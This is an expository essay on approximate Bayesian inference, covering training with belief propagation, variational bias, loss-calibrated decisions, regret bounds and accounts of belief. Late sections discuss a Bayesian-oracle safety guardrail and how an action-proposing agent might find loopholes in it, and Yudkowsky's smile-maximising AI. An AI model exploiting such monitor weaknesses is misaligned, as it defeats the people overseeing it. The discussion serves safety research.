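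Let α = 1 and β = −0.95. The sum α + β is 0.05, so exact inference gives +1. But α + 1.0893β is about −0.035, so belief propagation gives −1, which is the correct label in Kulesza and Pereira's training set. An auditor who correctly computed the implied belief would predict the opposite of the system's output and conclude that the model had learned the wrong label.

The disagreement can persist even when the implied belief is strong. Here it is weak, since the +1 state has e⁰·¹ times the weight of the other and therefore a probability of only 52.5%. But belief propagation's answer depends only on the sign, so multiplying both strengths by 100 doesn't change it, as long as the links also become strong enough to keep the nodes together. With α = 100 and β = −95, the model implies +1 with a probability of 99.995%, while the system still outputs −1. The disagreement does require fairly balanced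 evidence, because it arises only when α and β have opposite signs and the end nodes' strength exceeds that of the middle nodes by less than about 9%.

The strengths come from two learned weights, w₁ and w₂. In the first training case, α = w₁ and β = 0.95w₂, and the correct label is −1. In the second, α = w₂ and β = 0.95w₁, and the correct label is +1. With weights of (1, −1), belief propagation labels both cases correctly and exact inference labels both wrongly. With weights of (−1, 1), the results are reversed. If an engineer trained the system with belief propagation and then switched to exact inference, the system would get both training cases wrong.

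Not every learning program would find (1, −1). Kulesza and Pereira first tried the *perceptron*, a standard rule that changes the weights only after a mistake. It subtracts the features of a case when the system wrongly outputs +1 and adds them when the system wrongly outputs −1. The first case then changes the weights by (−1, −0.95) and the second by (0.95, 1). Belief propagation keeps getting both cases wrong, so every pass changes the weights by a net (−0.05, 0.05). This moves them further towards values that would suit exact inference, and training never succeeds. A search that tries many pairs of weights and checks the labels would find (1, −1).

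So running an approximate algorithm inside training makes the parameters compensate for it only if the learning rule responds correctly to the algorithm's output. The perceptron rule requires the system to always choose the answer with the highest score, which belief propagation doesn't do here. Wainwright's surrogate likelihood avoids the problem because the pseudomarginals are its exact derivatives.

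### A guarantee that does not make learning possible

Kulesza and Pereira's second example shows that a task can be impossible to learn even when the inference algorithm has a proven error bound. Three nodes form a triangle. Node 1 can be red or green, node 2 green or blue, and node 3 blue or red, so at most one link can join two nodes of the same colour. The system receives three numbers, one per link, and must make the nodes match on the link with the largest number. Each link has a positive reward if its nodes match, equal to the link's number multiplied by a learned weight.

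For the input (4, 3, 3), with all weights at 1, exact inference matches nodes 1 and 2, scores 4 and is correct. The approximate method is a *linear programming relaxation*, which makes the problem easy to solve by treating each choice of colour as a fraction between 0 and 1 instead of a yes-or-no decision. The relaxation can therefore make every node half one colour and half the other, so that each link counts as half a match. This scores (4 + 3 + 3) / 2 = 5, more than the correct answer's 4. The result is useless because it favours no colour at any node, but it satisfies the guarantee that the relaxed score is never more than 3/2 of the best real score.

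Raising the weight on the first link would fix this input, but the system must also handle (3, 4, 3) and (3, 3, 4). To label all three inputs correctly, four times any weight must exceed three times any other, so no weight can be less than 3/4 of another. On the input (4, 3, 3), if the first weight is w, the half-and-half answer then scores more than

½ × (4w + 3 × ¾w + 3 × ¾w) = 4.25w

while the correct answer scores 4w. By symmetry, the other inputs fail in the same way. The model can express the rule, since equal weights are enough for exact inference, but no weights make the model and this algorithm express it together. In the previous example, belief propagation needed unusual parameters to get the labels right, whereas here no such parameters exist.

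When suitable weights do exist, the same relaxation works well with the perceptron. Suppose that some weight vector of length 1 gives the correct answer a score at least γ higher than any other answer, including the fractional ones. Kulesza and Pereira prove that the perceptron then makes at most R²/γ² mistakes, where R is an upper limit on how much the features of two answers can differ. With R = 10 and γ = 0.5, the limit is 400 mistakes. The proof works because the relaxation finds the highest score in the set it searches, even though that set is larger than the original problem allows. For noisy data, they also give a probabilistic bound on the error on new cases. This bound grows as the features and weights get larger and shrinks with more training data.

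### Training for the output alone

A programmer who only cares about good predictions can train the inference algorithm's output directly instead of maximizing the likelihood. Domke (2013), in *Learning Graphical Model Parameters with Approximate Marginal Inference*, runs the algorithm on each training image and adjusts the parameters to raise the sum of the log probabilities it gives to the correct pixel labels. The loss doesn't include the exact marginals. In the version he calls *truncated fitting*, the algorithm stops after a fixed number of rounds, whether or not it has converged. Each round is differentiable, so the whole procedure can be trained like a neural network with one layer per round.

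One test used 200 photographs of horses for training and 128 for testing. The system had to decide whether each pixel belonged to a horse. The table gives the share of test pixels it got wrong.

| Inference algorithm | Trained with | Error after 10 rounds | Error after 40 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighted belief propagation | surrogate likelihood | 41.6% | 10.9% |
| Reweighted belief propagation | loss on the output | 9.4% | 9.3% |
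| Mean field | surrogate likelihood | 38.3% | 20.0% |
| Mean field | loss on the output | 10.8% | 10.6% |

A model that ignored the links between pixels had an error of 12.5%. Domke also tried the *pseudolikelihood*, a method that scores each pixel given its neighbours and needs no inference during training. Under certain conditions, it recovers the true parameters if the model is correct and there is enough data. Here its error was 24.9%, about twice that of the model that ignored the links.

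The inference algorithm is only one cause of this difference. The model was also wrong, since no simple grid model is the true source of horse photographs, so there were no true parameters for any method to recover. Domke separated the two causes in a small experiment on chains, where exact inference is possible. Training on the likelihood and training on the output gave nearly the same test error when the model was correct, but training on the output gave better predictions when he deliberately made the model wrong, even with exact inference. On the horses, the learned parameters therefore probably compensate for the model's faults as well as the algorithm's, and an inspector cannot tell from their values which part is which.

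Training on the output can also leave parameters undetermined. In the symmetric triangle, each variable is "yes" half the time, and belief propagation gives 50% whether a match scores 0.01, 0.5 or 0.9. A loss computed only on single variables is therefore the same for all of these scores and cannot select one. Domke offers a loss that also covers linked pairs, which would settle the score at 0.5 for ordinary belief propagation. Even then, training on ten rounds only determines what the algorithm outputs after ten rounds. An inspector who runs it for a thousand, hoping to get closer to the system's beliefs, may get an output that was never tested in training.

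The argument for Scientist AI depends on the assumption that more computation brings the answers closer to the right ones. This assumption is reasonable if a fixed prior over theories determines the right answer. But if training adjusts the theories' probabilities to suit a particular inference network, replacing that network with a better one can make the answers worse, as exact inference did in the example with four nodes.

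### Biased parameters and hidden quantities

Wainwright's errors cancel because the training data contain the quantities whose marginals the algorithm gets wrong, but often the data don't contain them. *Variational expectation maximisation*, a common way to fit models with hidden quantities, alternates between improving the approximate posterior q and improving the parameters. Both steps raise the objective used for variational autoencoders, which is the log-probability of the data minus the divergence from q to the posterior. The parameters that maximise this objective need not be the ones that make the data most probable, because a slightly worse fit can give a higher value if the simple family can approximate its posterior more closely. Turner and Sahani (2011), in *Two problems with variational expectation maximisation for time series models*, found systematic biases of this kind in simple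 models of data that change over time.

A small example makes the bias easy to calculate. Suppose each observation is the sum of two hidden effects, a and b, plus noise with a variance of 1. The effects are independent and normal with mean 0, and the only unknown parameter is their common variance, v. If v is really 1, the observations have a variance of 3, and maximising the likelihood with unlimited data gives v = 1. Once the observation is known, a and b are correlated, because if a is larger, b must be smaller to give the same sum. The mean-field family can't represent this correlation. When q is the best mean-field approximation, the objective per observation is, apart from a constant,

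−3 / (2(1 + 2v)) − log(1 + v)

which is largest at v ≈ 0.59. Compared with v = 1, this value lowers the log-likelihood by 0.028 nats per observation but reduces the divergence by 0.069. The program therefore reports hidden effects with little more than half their true variance, however much data it has.

These errors add up. The correct posterior variance of a is 0.67, but mean-field inference gives 0.50 with the true v and 0.37 with the learned v. The computed mean of a also falls, from the correct one third of the observation to 27% of it. The data don't correct these errors, because nobody observes a. Even for new observations, the fitted model predicts a variance of 2.19 instead of 3. Using the same approximation for fitting and prediction therefore does not guarantee good results.

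The size of the bias depends on both the model and the approximation. Turner and Sahani found that a simple approximation such as mean field can lead to less bias than a more elaborate one. But Cheema, in *Understanding Local Linearisation in Variational Gaussian Process State Space Models*, proves that the mean-field assumption causes excessive bias in the process noise of one family of time-series models. The process noise describes how unpredictably the hidden state changes from one step to the next, and an engineer might well read the biased estimate as a fact about the physical system.

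The bias in the example with a and b disappears if the program can choose its own hidden quantities. It can describe the same observations with two new quantities, one proportional to a + b and the other to a − b. The observation carries no information about the difference, so the two remain independent in the posterior and mean-field inference is exact. The program then learns v = 1, and the computed beliefs equal the implied ones. But those beliefs are now about the new quantities rather than the two separate effects the engineer had in mind.

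A variational autoencoder has this freedom because nobody fixes in advance what its hidden numbers stand for. The training objective favors decoders whose posteriors the encoder can represent. Cremer, Li and Duvenaud found signs of this in the networks whose gaps they measured, where the decoder had partly learned to accommodate the encoder's simple family of distributions. A small family gap can therefore mean that the model has adapted to the approximation, so it doesn't show that the approximation would suit a model whose hidden quantities have meanings fixed in advance.

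People can sometimes work out afterwards what the hidden quantities stand for. *Unbiased Learning of Deep Generative Models* (2023) combines a neural network with a time-series model that switches between discrete hidden states, and uses the combination to segment recordings of human motion. Recordings of different people performing the same action, such as walking or sitting, get similar sequences of states. Someone can name a state by looking at the movements the trained system assigns to it, but the name then describes the output of the model and the inference procedure together.

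## Choosing actions from an approximation

A system that has fitted its parameters and computed its beliefs still has to decide what to do. The standard rule is to choose the action with the highest *expected utility*:

EU(a) = Σ over states s of P(s | evidence) × U(a, s)

U(a, s) measures how good the outcome is if the agent takes action a and the state is s. The posterior doesn't depend on U, so a statistician can compute it once, without knowing which decisions it will be used for. *Variational Bayesian Decision-making for Continuous Utilities* (2019) points out that computing the posterior separately from the decision is optimal only if the posterior is exact. An agent that puts a computed belief into the formula in place of the exact posterior may choose a worse action, and how much worse depends on the decision.

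### When the wrong belief leads to the wrong action

For the normal posterior over x and y with a correlation of 0.9, mean-field inference returns a variance of 0.19 for x instead of 1. Suppose the agent loses 20 units if x exceeds 1, and can prevent the loss by spending 1 unit on a precaution. The precaution is worthwhile if the probability that x exceeds 1 is above 1/20, or 5%. The model implies a probability of 15.9%, but the agent computes 1.1% and so does nothing. It expects to lose 0.22 units, while the model implies an expected loss of 3.17.

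The same approximation leads to the opposite mistake if the danger is that x − y exceeds 1, because mean-field inference overstates the variance of the difference.

| Danger | Implied probability | Computed probability | Best action | Agent's action | Extra expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x exceeds 1 | 15.9% | 1.1% | precaution | nothing | 2.17 |
| x − y exceeds 1 | 1.3% | 5.2% | nothing | precaution | 0.75 |

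With other stakes, the error would be harmless. In the first case, the agent chooses wrongly only if the threshold lies between 1.1% and 15.9%, so the possible loss must be between about 6 and 92 times the price of the precaution. The agent would still be right to do nothing if the loss were only twice the price, and to take the precaution if it were a thousand times the price.

### Spending accuracy where the decision needs it

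If only some errors matter, an algorithm could try to avoid those and tolerate the rest. Lacoste-Julien, Huszár and Ghahramani (2011), in *Approximate inference for the loss-calibrated Bayesian*, proposed judging an approximation q by the decision it leads to:

d(p, q) = (expected loss of q's best action) − (expected loss of p's best action)

Both expectations use the exact posterior p. The last column of the table lists d. Choosing q to make d small is called *loss-calibrated inference*.

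Their example is the operator of a nuclear plant who doesn't know its temperature. Shutting the plant down has a moderate cost, but running it above a critical temperature causes a meltdown. Standard approximations can fail here, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the posterior over temperature has a peak at 500 degrees with 95% of the probability and another at 560 degrees with 5%, each with a standard deviation of 10, and the critical temperature is 550. If a meltdown costs 100 times as much as a shutdown, the operator should shut down whenever the probability of exceeding 550 is above 1%, and under this posterior it is 4.2%.

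Ordinary variational inference with a single normal distribution fits the large peak and gives a probability of practically zero. A normal distribution with the correct overall mean and variance gives 0.2%. With either approximation, the agent keeps the plant running. A normal distribution centred on 500 with a standard deviation of 25 describes the large peak badly, but it gives 2.3% and leads to the right decision, the same one the agent would make using the exact posterior.

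A distribution centred on 600 degrees, which makes a meltdown nearly certain, would be just as good, since d depends only on which of the two actions is better under the distribution. Someone who took that distribution as a description of the plant would be badly misled. A belief chosen for one decision can be useless for another, so if the cost of a shutdown changes, the operator may have to run the inference again.

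Computing d exactly requires the posterior that nobody can compute. Lacoste-Julien and colleagues therefore used an algorithm that starts with a provisional action and alternates between two steps. One step fits q to a reweighted posterior, in which each state has the weight

posterior probability × (M − loss of the provisional action in that state)

where M is a constant larger than any possible loss. The other step picks a new action using q. The reweighting favours states in which the provisional action turns out well, which can make the algorithm optimistic about its own plans. Suppose a shutdown costs 1, a meltdown costs 100 and M is 101. If the provisional action is to keep running, the dangerous temperatures get a weight of 0.042 × 1 and the safe ones 0.958 × 101. The computed probability of danger drops to 0.04%, the algorithm concludes that running the plant is right, and it stops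 there. If it starts from a shutdown, both weights contain the same factor, so the probability stays at 4.2% and the plant stays off. With M at 1,000, both starting points lead to a shutdown. As M grows further, the method turns into ordinary variational inference.

A better general approximation also outperformed a calibrated poor one in their experiments. They generated 100 small classification problems and measured the extra expected loss on a scale from 0 (as good as the exact posterior) to 1 (always choosing wrongly). When the loss from missing a positive case was about five times the loss from a false alarm, calibration reduced a simple approximation's extra loss from 0.0099 to 0.0084. When the ratio was 20, the extra loss fell only from 0.1891 to 0.1890. *Expectation propagation*, which ignores losses but approximates this kind of posterior well, had extra losses of 0.0011 and 0.0033.

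*Loss-calibrated expectation propagation for approximate Bayesian decision-making* (2022) later took the natural next step of calibrating the better method. *Post-hoc loss-calibration for Bayesian neural networks* (2021) makes the correction after the inference is finished. In the 2019 work on continuous utilities, the aim is only to fine-tune the approximation, so that it still describes the posterior almost as well as the standard one. This limits how much the approximation misleads an inspector, but she still needs to know the utilities to interpret the computed belief.

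### Deciding from a few samples

An agent can also save computation by stopping early. Vul, Goodman and colleagues (2014), in *One and Done?*, studied an agent that draws k states from the posterior and takes the action that is right in most of them. Suppose there are two actions and the better one is right with probability p. If q is the probability that a majority of the samples favours the better action, the agent is right with probability

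qp + (1 − q)(1 − p)

When p is 70%, an agent that knows the exact posterior is right 70% of the time. An agent that draws one sample picks the better action 70% of the time, so it is right 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of the time. The table also gives the average over decisions of all difficulties, with p equally likely to be anywhere between 50% and 100%.

| Samples | Right when p is 70% | Right on average |
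|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58.0% | 66.7% |
| 3 | 61.4% | 70.0% |
| 5 | 63.5% | 71.4% |
| exact posterior | 70.0% | 75.0% |

With no samples, the agent guesses and is right half the time. On average, the first sample therefore provides two thirds of the improvement over guessing that the exact posterior would provide. One sample gives almost no information about whether p is 60% or 90%, but the agent only has to choose an action.

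Whether more samples are worthwhile depends on how long they take. Suppose a right choice earns a point, a wrong one loses a point, and each sample takes a second. If acting takes 5 seconds, an hour of decisions earns 200 points with one sample per decision, 180 with three and 154 with five. If acting takes 20 seconds, the totals are 57, 63 and 62, so three samples are best. Vul and colleagues found that with this scoring, one sample is the best policy whenever acting takes less than about ten times as long as drawing a sample. Policies that stop as soon as the samples clearly favour one option gave much the same result.

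When researchers ask people how long a cake will take to bake, given that it has been in the oven for 45 minutes, the median answer is close to the best Bayesian prediction. But individual answers vary about as widely as the posterior itself, as if each person had drawn one or a few samples from it. Across 25 earlier experiments on repeated guessing, people also seemed to use more samples when more money was at stake (a correlation of 0.61). This evidence is suggestive at best, because the experiments differed in other ways too and researchers inferred the number of samples from people's choices.

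The case for stopping early depends on the samples coming from the posterior, the agent making many similar decisions, and no single mistake causing a very large loss. In the power plant example, a single mistake can cause a very large loss. An operator who draws one temperature will see a dangerous one only 4.2% of the time and will otherwise keep the plant running, so her expected loss averages about 4.1 times what she would lose by shutting down. Even if she draws 50 samples and shuts down if any of them is dangerous, she will miss the danger 12% of the time.

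She could do better by drawing dangerous temperatures more often and giving each of them less weight in the final calculation. *Over-representation of extreme events in decision-making* suggests that people's tendency to think too readily of extreme events might be a sensible use of limited time for a similar reason. An inspector who saw only the samples, without their weights, would overestimate how likely the agent thought a disaster was.

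### Guarantees that do not need a posterior

All of these methods still treat the posterior as the target. Steinhardt argued in *A Fervent Defense of Frequentist Statistics* that approximating the posterior is often the wrong way to deal with limited computation. One example is a list of a million unknown numbers, of which 100 are drawn from a normal distribution and the rest are zero. The task is to recover the list from 10,000 weighted sums of its entries, with the weights known. The model is completely specified, but computing the exact posterior means considering about 10⁴⁴² ways of choosing which 100 numbers are not zero. A standard non-Bayesian method is to find, among the lists that fit the sums, the one with the smallest total absolute value. If the weights are random, this is almost certainly the right list, and a computer can find it efficiently.

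Yudkowsky, who regards Bayes as a background theory rather than a set of algorithms, answered that he would try much the same method. A theory of knowledge would be discredited if it gave a wrong answer even with unlimited computing power and a well-calibrated prior. Steinhardt's example shows only that the posterior can be a poor guide to designing an algorithm, but that is the claim that matters to someone with a limited computer.

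Steinhardt's preferred alternative is *online learning*, which gives guarantees without any assumption about how the data arise. His example is a person who knows nothing about horses but hears K advisers before each race. The bettor's *regret* is the difference between his total cost and that of the best adviser. One standard strategy gives each adviser the weight

exp(−η × that adviser's total cost so far)

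and divides the stake among their recommendations in proportion to the weights. If every cost lies between 0 and 1 and the bettor sets η to √(8 ln K / T), then after T races

regret / T ≤ √(ln K / (2T))

With a billion advisers and 10,000 races, the bettor's average cost is at most 0.032 above the best adviser's. This holds even if an opponent who knows the strategy rigs the races.

The strategy is equivalent to Bayesian updating from a uniform prior when η = 1, the advisers state probabilities, and an adviser's loss is −log of the probability it gave to what happened. Each adviser's weight is then the product of those probabilities, which is its posterior probability once normalized. Steinhardt notes that Bayesian updating is the right strategy for this measure of error, while other measures lead to other strategies. The combined forecast's total loss is never more than ln K above the best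 adviser's, even if no adviser is correct about how the data arise. A Bayesian therefore has the same guarantee if the posterior over advisers is exact.

A 2014 blog post, *adversarial bandit is not statistics problem*, objected that playing against an all-knowing opponent belongs to game theory, which may be true but doesn't weaken the guarantee. The guarantee has more serious limits. If all the advisers are bad, the bettor may do badly too. An average can also hide disasters. If a loss of 1 stands for a meltdown, a regret of 0.032 per round over 10,000 rounds allows about 320 more meltdowns than the best adviser would have had. The comparison also takes the sequence of races as given. When an agent's actions change its later circumstances, the best adviser's record on that sequence doesn't show how the agent would have done by following that adviser from the start.

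Yudkowsky made a related point by imagining an AI that maximises smiles. At first it makes people happy, but once it has the power to do so, it fills the universe with tiny smiley faces, so its earlier good record offers no protection. Steinhardt sketched an answer in which the AI can always consult its programmers for a small fixed penalty, and would prefer this to any action of uncertain value. He admitted that this needed an upper limit on the regret of the other actions, which he did not supply. He also argued that nobody is safe without any assumptions, since moving a speck of dust might destroy the universe, and that a Bayesian merely gives such possibilities a low prior. Neither had a method that would work, but Yudkowsky's example shows the kind of decision for which a regret bound is least useful.

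More recent work has extended these guarantees. *In Defense of Defensive Forecasting* (2025) surveys algorithms that predict by correcting their past mistakes, and whose predictions stay calibrated whatever happens. The algorithms need no model of the world, so someone inspecting such a system has no belief implied by a model to compare with its output.

### A bound on the probability of harm

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, by Bengio and six colleagues, returns to the posterior but tries to guard against rare disasters. Each theory about the world gives a probability that a proposed action will do harm. A guardrail could average these probabilities over the posterior and reject the action if the average is too high. But the average can be low when the theory that predicts harm is improbable and true. The proposed guardrail uses the most pessimistic theory that is still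 plausible:

1. Rank the theories from most to least probable, given the data.
2. Keep a theory if its posterior probability is at least α times the total for all theories ranked at or above it.
3. Reject the action if any theory on the list gives a probability of harm above the limit.

If α is below δ × (prior probability of the true theory), then with probability at least 1 − δ the highest estimate on the list is never below the true probability of harm, however long the system runs. The proof uses the fact that, under exact updating, 1 divided by the true theory's posterior probability does not rise on average when that theory generates the data. By a classical inequality, a positive quantity that does not rise on average has at most a probability δ of ever reaching 1/δ times its starting value. The true theory's posterior therefore has at most a probability δ of ever falling to δ times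 its prior. If the prior is 1% and δ is 5%, there is at least a 95% chance that the posterior never falls below 0.05%, so the true theory stays on the list if α is below 0.05%.

Suppose α is 0.0004, the limit on harm is 5%, and the posterior covers three theories.

| Theory | Exact posterior | Approximate posterior | Probability of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90.0% | 90.1% | 0.1% |
| B | 9.9% | 9.9% | 1% |
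| C | 0.1% | 0% | 60% |

With the exact posterior, the average probability of harm is 0.25%, so an averaging guardrail allows the action. The cautious guardrail keeps theory C on its list and rejects the action. With the approximate posterior, which is never off by more than a tenth of a percentage point, the average falls only slightly, to 0.19%. But C drops off the list and the highest estimate of harm falls from 60% to 1%, so the cautious guardrail allows the action too.

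If a computed posterior misplaces at most 0.1% of the total probability, the average over theories moves by at most 0.1 percentage points. The average is therefore robust to approximation, but unlike the cautious estimate, it isn't guaranteed to cover the true theory. An approximation can break the cautious estimate's guarantee by leaving a single improbable theory off its list. Bengio and colleagues say this list is much harder to approximate than the posterior.

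Part of the guarantee still holds if the relative error is bounded. Suppose the computed posterior never understates the true theory's probability by more than a factor of 10. Dividing α by 10 then keeps the true theory on the list whenever exact inference would have been certain to keep it, but it also admits more pessimistic theories and rejects more harmless actions. However, nobody can determine that factor by inspecting the system, and the usual methods give little reason to expect it to be small. Variational inference tends to miss minor peaks. A sampler needs about 6,000 independent draws to have a 95% chance of finding a theory with a posterior of 0.05% at least once. Bengio and colleagues list the correction for approximation error as an open problem, and suggest amortized networks and better sampling for estimating the posterior. They also warn that the agent proposing the actions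 might learn to find loopholes in the estimator. If the estimator wrongly approves one dangerous action in 1,000 and its errors are independent, an agent that proposes 1,000 dangerous actions has a 63% chance of getting at least one approved.

Their experiment used a problem small enough for exact inference, so it didn't test approximation. An agent repeatedly chose among ten actions with unknown average rewards, and an unusually high reward caused an explosion that ended the game. The agent considered 1,024 theories, all equally probable at the start. With α close to 0, the cautious guardrail rejected almost every action, so the agent rarely died but earned little. With α close to 1, it rejected few actions and the agent died often. With intermediate values, it did about as well as simple averaging. For the theorem to give a 95% guarantee, α would have to be below about 0.00005, and in this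 problem an agent with α that low would do hardly anything.

The theorem also requires the true theory to have a positive prior probability. *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, an unsigned draft, objects that checking this amounts to checking that the system's model of the world is adequate, which is much of what people wanted the guarantee for. The original work shows how exact inference can go wrong when the condition fails. Suppose a coin is fair, but the system considers only two theories, that heads come up 60% of the time and that they come up 40% of the time. Twelve more heads than tails make the first theory 130 times as probable as the second, and twelve more tails than heads do the reverse. As the flips continue, the system becomes nearly certain of each false theory in turn, infinitely often.

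### What incoherent beliefs cost

Some approximations also give answers that contradict each other. The classic argument against incoherent beliefs uses a *Dutch book*, a set of bets that the agent considers individually fair or better but that together lose money whatever happens.

For example, in the triangle whose pairs are weighted toward differing, belief propagation gives each pair a 99% probability of differing. An agent that trusts these numbers will pay 99 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if A and B differ, and the same for a ticket on each of the other pairs. The three tickets cost $2.97 but return at most $2, because at most two of the pairs can differ, so the agent is certain to lose at least 97 cents. With the correct probability of about 67% for each pair, the three tickets would cost about $2, and the agent would no longer be certain to lose money.

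Steinhardt wasn't impressed by such arguments. He compared them to stopping a trader who is about to run a profitable program and insisting that he first check that no subset of the trades will lose money. The check would slow the program down, and the trader could earn more by writing another program. Yudkowsky replied that a principle that inherently produces Dutch books can't be right, because some of its answers must be wrong even with unlimited computation. Both can be right, since Steinhardt was asking how to spend limited effort and Yudkowsky was asking what counts as a correct answer.

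How much a working system loses depends on which bets it faces. An opponent who can see its probabilities, choose the bets and repeat them can take its money indefinitely. Finding those bets may be difficult, because deciding whether a large set of probabilities is coherent is NP-hard in general. The agent can also lose money without an opponent. If a company can install a device on each pair for 90 cents, and each device earns a dollar only if its pair differs, the agent will order all three and lose at least 70 cents. This can happen whenever one system makes several decisions whose results add up. If the agent acts only on the separate probabilities of A, B and C, which belief propagation gets right here, it loses nothing from the contradiction.

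An agent with coherent beliefs can still make serious mistakes. The mean-field approximation for x and y is a proper joint distribution, so no set of simultaneous bets on x and y priced by it can guarantee a loss. But an agent that relies on it does nothing about a danger that has a 15.9% probability, which adds 2.17 units to its expected loss each time.

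## Which of these quantities is the agent's belief

The mean-field agent does nothing about the danger because it computes a probability of only 1.1%. One could say that it believes the danger is unlikely, or that it believes its model, which implies 15.9%, and has worked out the consequences badly. One could also ignore its internals and take its belief to be whatever probability makes the best sense of its choices.

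These three answers differ for the machine that orders a scan when more than 10% of its simulated patients are ill. With 100 simulated patients, it orders a scan in about 57% of runs. An agent that maximises expected utility with a fixed belief would either always order a scan or never order one, unless its belief were exactly 10%, where it would be indifferent. So 10% is the only fixed belief that fits the machine's record.

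| | 100 simulated patients | 100,000 simulated patients |
|---|---|---|
| Implied belief | 15.4% | 15.4% |
| Computed belief | 0% in about 40% of runs, otherwise mostly between 10% and 50% | usually within one percentage point of 15.4% |
| Belief that fits the choices | exactly 10% | anything above 10% |

If the owner lowers the threshold to 5%, the machine with 100 simulated patients orders scans in nearly 60% of runs. The belief that fits its choices is then exactly 5%, although its model and inference algorithm have not changed.

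### Believing everything that follows

Logicians ran into a similar problem with all-or-nothing beliefs. The standard formal account, which goes back to the philosopher Jaakko Hintikka in 1962, counts a sentence as believed if it is true in every possible world compatible with what the agent believes. Logical truths hold in all possible worlds, so every agent believes all of them. An agent that believes p and believes that p implies q must also believe q. This property is called *logical omniscience*, and no person or computer has it. The philosopher Robert Stalnaker objected in 1991 that such an agent would have no use for computation, because it would already know every answer.

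Hintikka considered reading his formalism as a description of what follows from an agent's knowledge, rather than the knowledge itself, but did not favour doing so. Levesque (1984) adopted this reading in *A Logic of Implicit and Explicit Belief*. He called whatever follows from an agent's beliefs *implicit belief* and gave a separate account of *explicit belief*, which he thought was a better basis for programs that store facts and reason from them. His account replaces possible worlds with situations, in which a sentence can be true, false, both or neither. An agent can therefore explicitly believe p and "p implies q" without explicitly believing q. *Belief, Awareness, and Limited Reasoning* extended this logic to several agents with beliefs about each other's beliefs. It also developed a logic in which an agent must be aware of a concept before it can have explicit beliefs about it.

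Lorini and Romero, in *Decision Procedures for Epistemic Logic Exploiting Belief Bases*, make a simpler distinction. An agent's explicit beliefs are the facts stored in its belief base, and its implicit beliefs are everything it could deduce from them. By this definition, the scan machine explicitly believes the three percentages in its model and implicitly believes 15.4%.

But the definition doesn't cover the 0% that the machine often computes, which is neither stored in the base nor deducible from it. In these logics, a limited reasoner misses some conclusions but never draws one that doesn't follow. A system that infers approximately can also reach definite conclusions that contradict its model. Implicit belief is still useful for criticism, since we can tell a doctor who accepts the three percentages that she is committed to 15.4%, but it is much less useful for predicting what she will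 do.

### Beliefs that change through thinking alone

Perhaps the agent's belief is whatever it has worked out so far. An example from Hacking's *Slightly more realistic personal probability* (1967) supports this view. A person must bet money on a remote digit of π. The theory of personal probability, which treats probabilities as degrees of confidence, requires her to compute the digit first, even if the computation costs more than the prize.

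Suppose a ticket costs $1.50 and pays $10 if the digit is a 7. If she gives each digit a probability of 10%, the ticket is worth $1 to her and she refuses it. If she computed the digit first, she would buy the ticket only when it was a winner, for an average gain of 0.1 × $8.50, or 85 cents, so she should not compute the digit if doing so costs more than that. Her 10% is a sensible belief to act on, although the definition of π implies a probability of either 0 or 100%.

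The statistician I. J. Good called probabilities that change through thinking alone *dynamic probabilities*. The scan machine's computed belief can change this way, from 0% after 100 simulated patients to 15.2% after 100,000, with no new information about the real patient. So a computed belief always depends on how far the computation has run, and predicting what the system will do requires the belief it has when it acts.

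*Subjective Probability as Sampling Propensity* (Icard, 2016) recounts that Good also distinguished two kinds of personal probability. A person's *psychological* probabilities are those that others can infer from her behaviour, including what she says. Her *subjective* probabilities are the ones she reaches by using probability theory and mature judgment to make the psychological ones consistent. Good did not expect psychological probabilities to obey the rules of probability. In his terms, the 99% pair probabilities that belief propagation gives in the triangle resemble psychological probabilities that nobody has yet checked for consistency.

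### Belief as a tendency to sample

The scan machine calculates a percentage, but some psychologists think the brain usually doesn't. In *The sampling brain*, Sanborn and Chater (2017) defend their 2016 proposal that the entire state of the brain at any moment is a single sample from a posterior. A network of simple units can learn to produce such samples without any unit or connection representing a probability. With unlimited samples, the brain's judgments would obey the laws of probability, but with only a few, they go wrong in systematic ways.

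In the *conjunction fallacy*, people judge "A and B" to be more probable than A alone. In *The Bayesian Sampler*, Zhu, Sanborn and Chater (2020) explain this by supposing that people correct for small samples. Somebody who imagines a situation twice and sees rain both times shouldn't conclude that rain is certain, so she moves her estimate towards 50%. One such correction turns k occurrences in n samples into (k + 1) / (n + 2). Suppose A has a probability of 10% and she draws ten samples to judge it. Her average estimate is 2/12, or 16.7%. If "A and B" has a probability of 8% but is harder to imagine, she may draw only five samples, and her average estimate is 1.4/7, or 20%. The correction makes individual estimates more accurate but less coherent with each other.

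Such errors are only indirect evidence about what happens in the brain. Sanborn and Chater argued that a sampler makes several of these errors when it stays in one peak of the posterior. But they acknowledge that a brain might make the same errors if it approximates the whole posterior with a single normal distribution, as in variational inference. From the errors alone, it is therefore hard to tell whether the brain holds samples or the mean and variance of a distribution.

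If the brain holds only samples, it might seem to have no probabilities at all. Icard argues that it does have them, in the form of tendencies. He illustrates this with a small network that represents which of five things a room contains: a chair, a lamp, a window, a stove or a sink. Each is a unit that can be on or off, and a number on each of the ten connections describes how strongly two things go together. The network repeatedly picks a unit at random and turns it on with probability

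1 / (1 + e^(−net input))

where the net input is the sum of the connection strengths from the units that are currently on. To ask about a room with a window and a lamp, one holds those two units on and lets the network run. After enough steps, the chair is on with a probability of 81%. If the stove and the sink are held on instead, the figure is 24%. The ten numbers determine the answers to 80 such conditional questions, but none of those answers is written down anywhere.

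For Icard, a person's subjective probability for an event is the tendency of her mental model to produce that event as a sample. He requires this tendency to reflect how plausible things look to the agent, respond to evidence, and combine with the agent's goals to guide action. On this account, the scan machine's belief is 15.4% in every run, even when it computes 0%, because each simulated patient who tests positive has a 15.4% chance of being ill. So when a sampler is exact, the implied belief is present in the machine as a physical tendency that someone can measure by running the machine many times.

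Icard's view that a system's sampling tendencies represent its beliefs doesn't work with a biased sampler. A Metropolis chain stuck in one peak of a two-peaked posterior has practically no tendency to produce values from the other. Icard would have to say either that the system gives the other peak a probability of 0% or that its tendencies don't represent its beliefs.

Some of his evidence comes from Edward Vul and Harold Pashler, who asked people the same factual question twice. The average of a person's two guesses was more accurate than either guess alone, and averaging helped more when the guesses were three weeks apart. This suggests that the guesses are draws from a distribution that contains more knowledge than any single guess.

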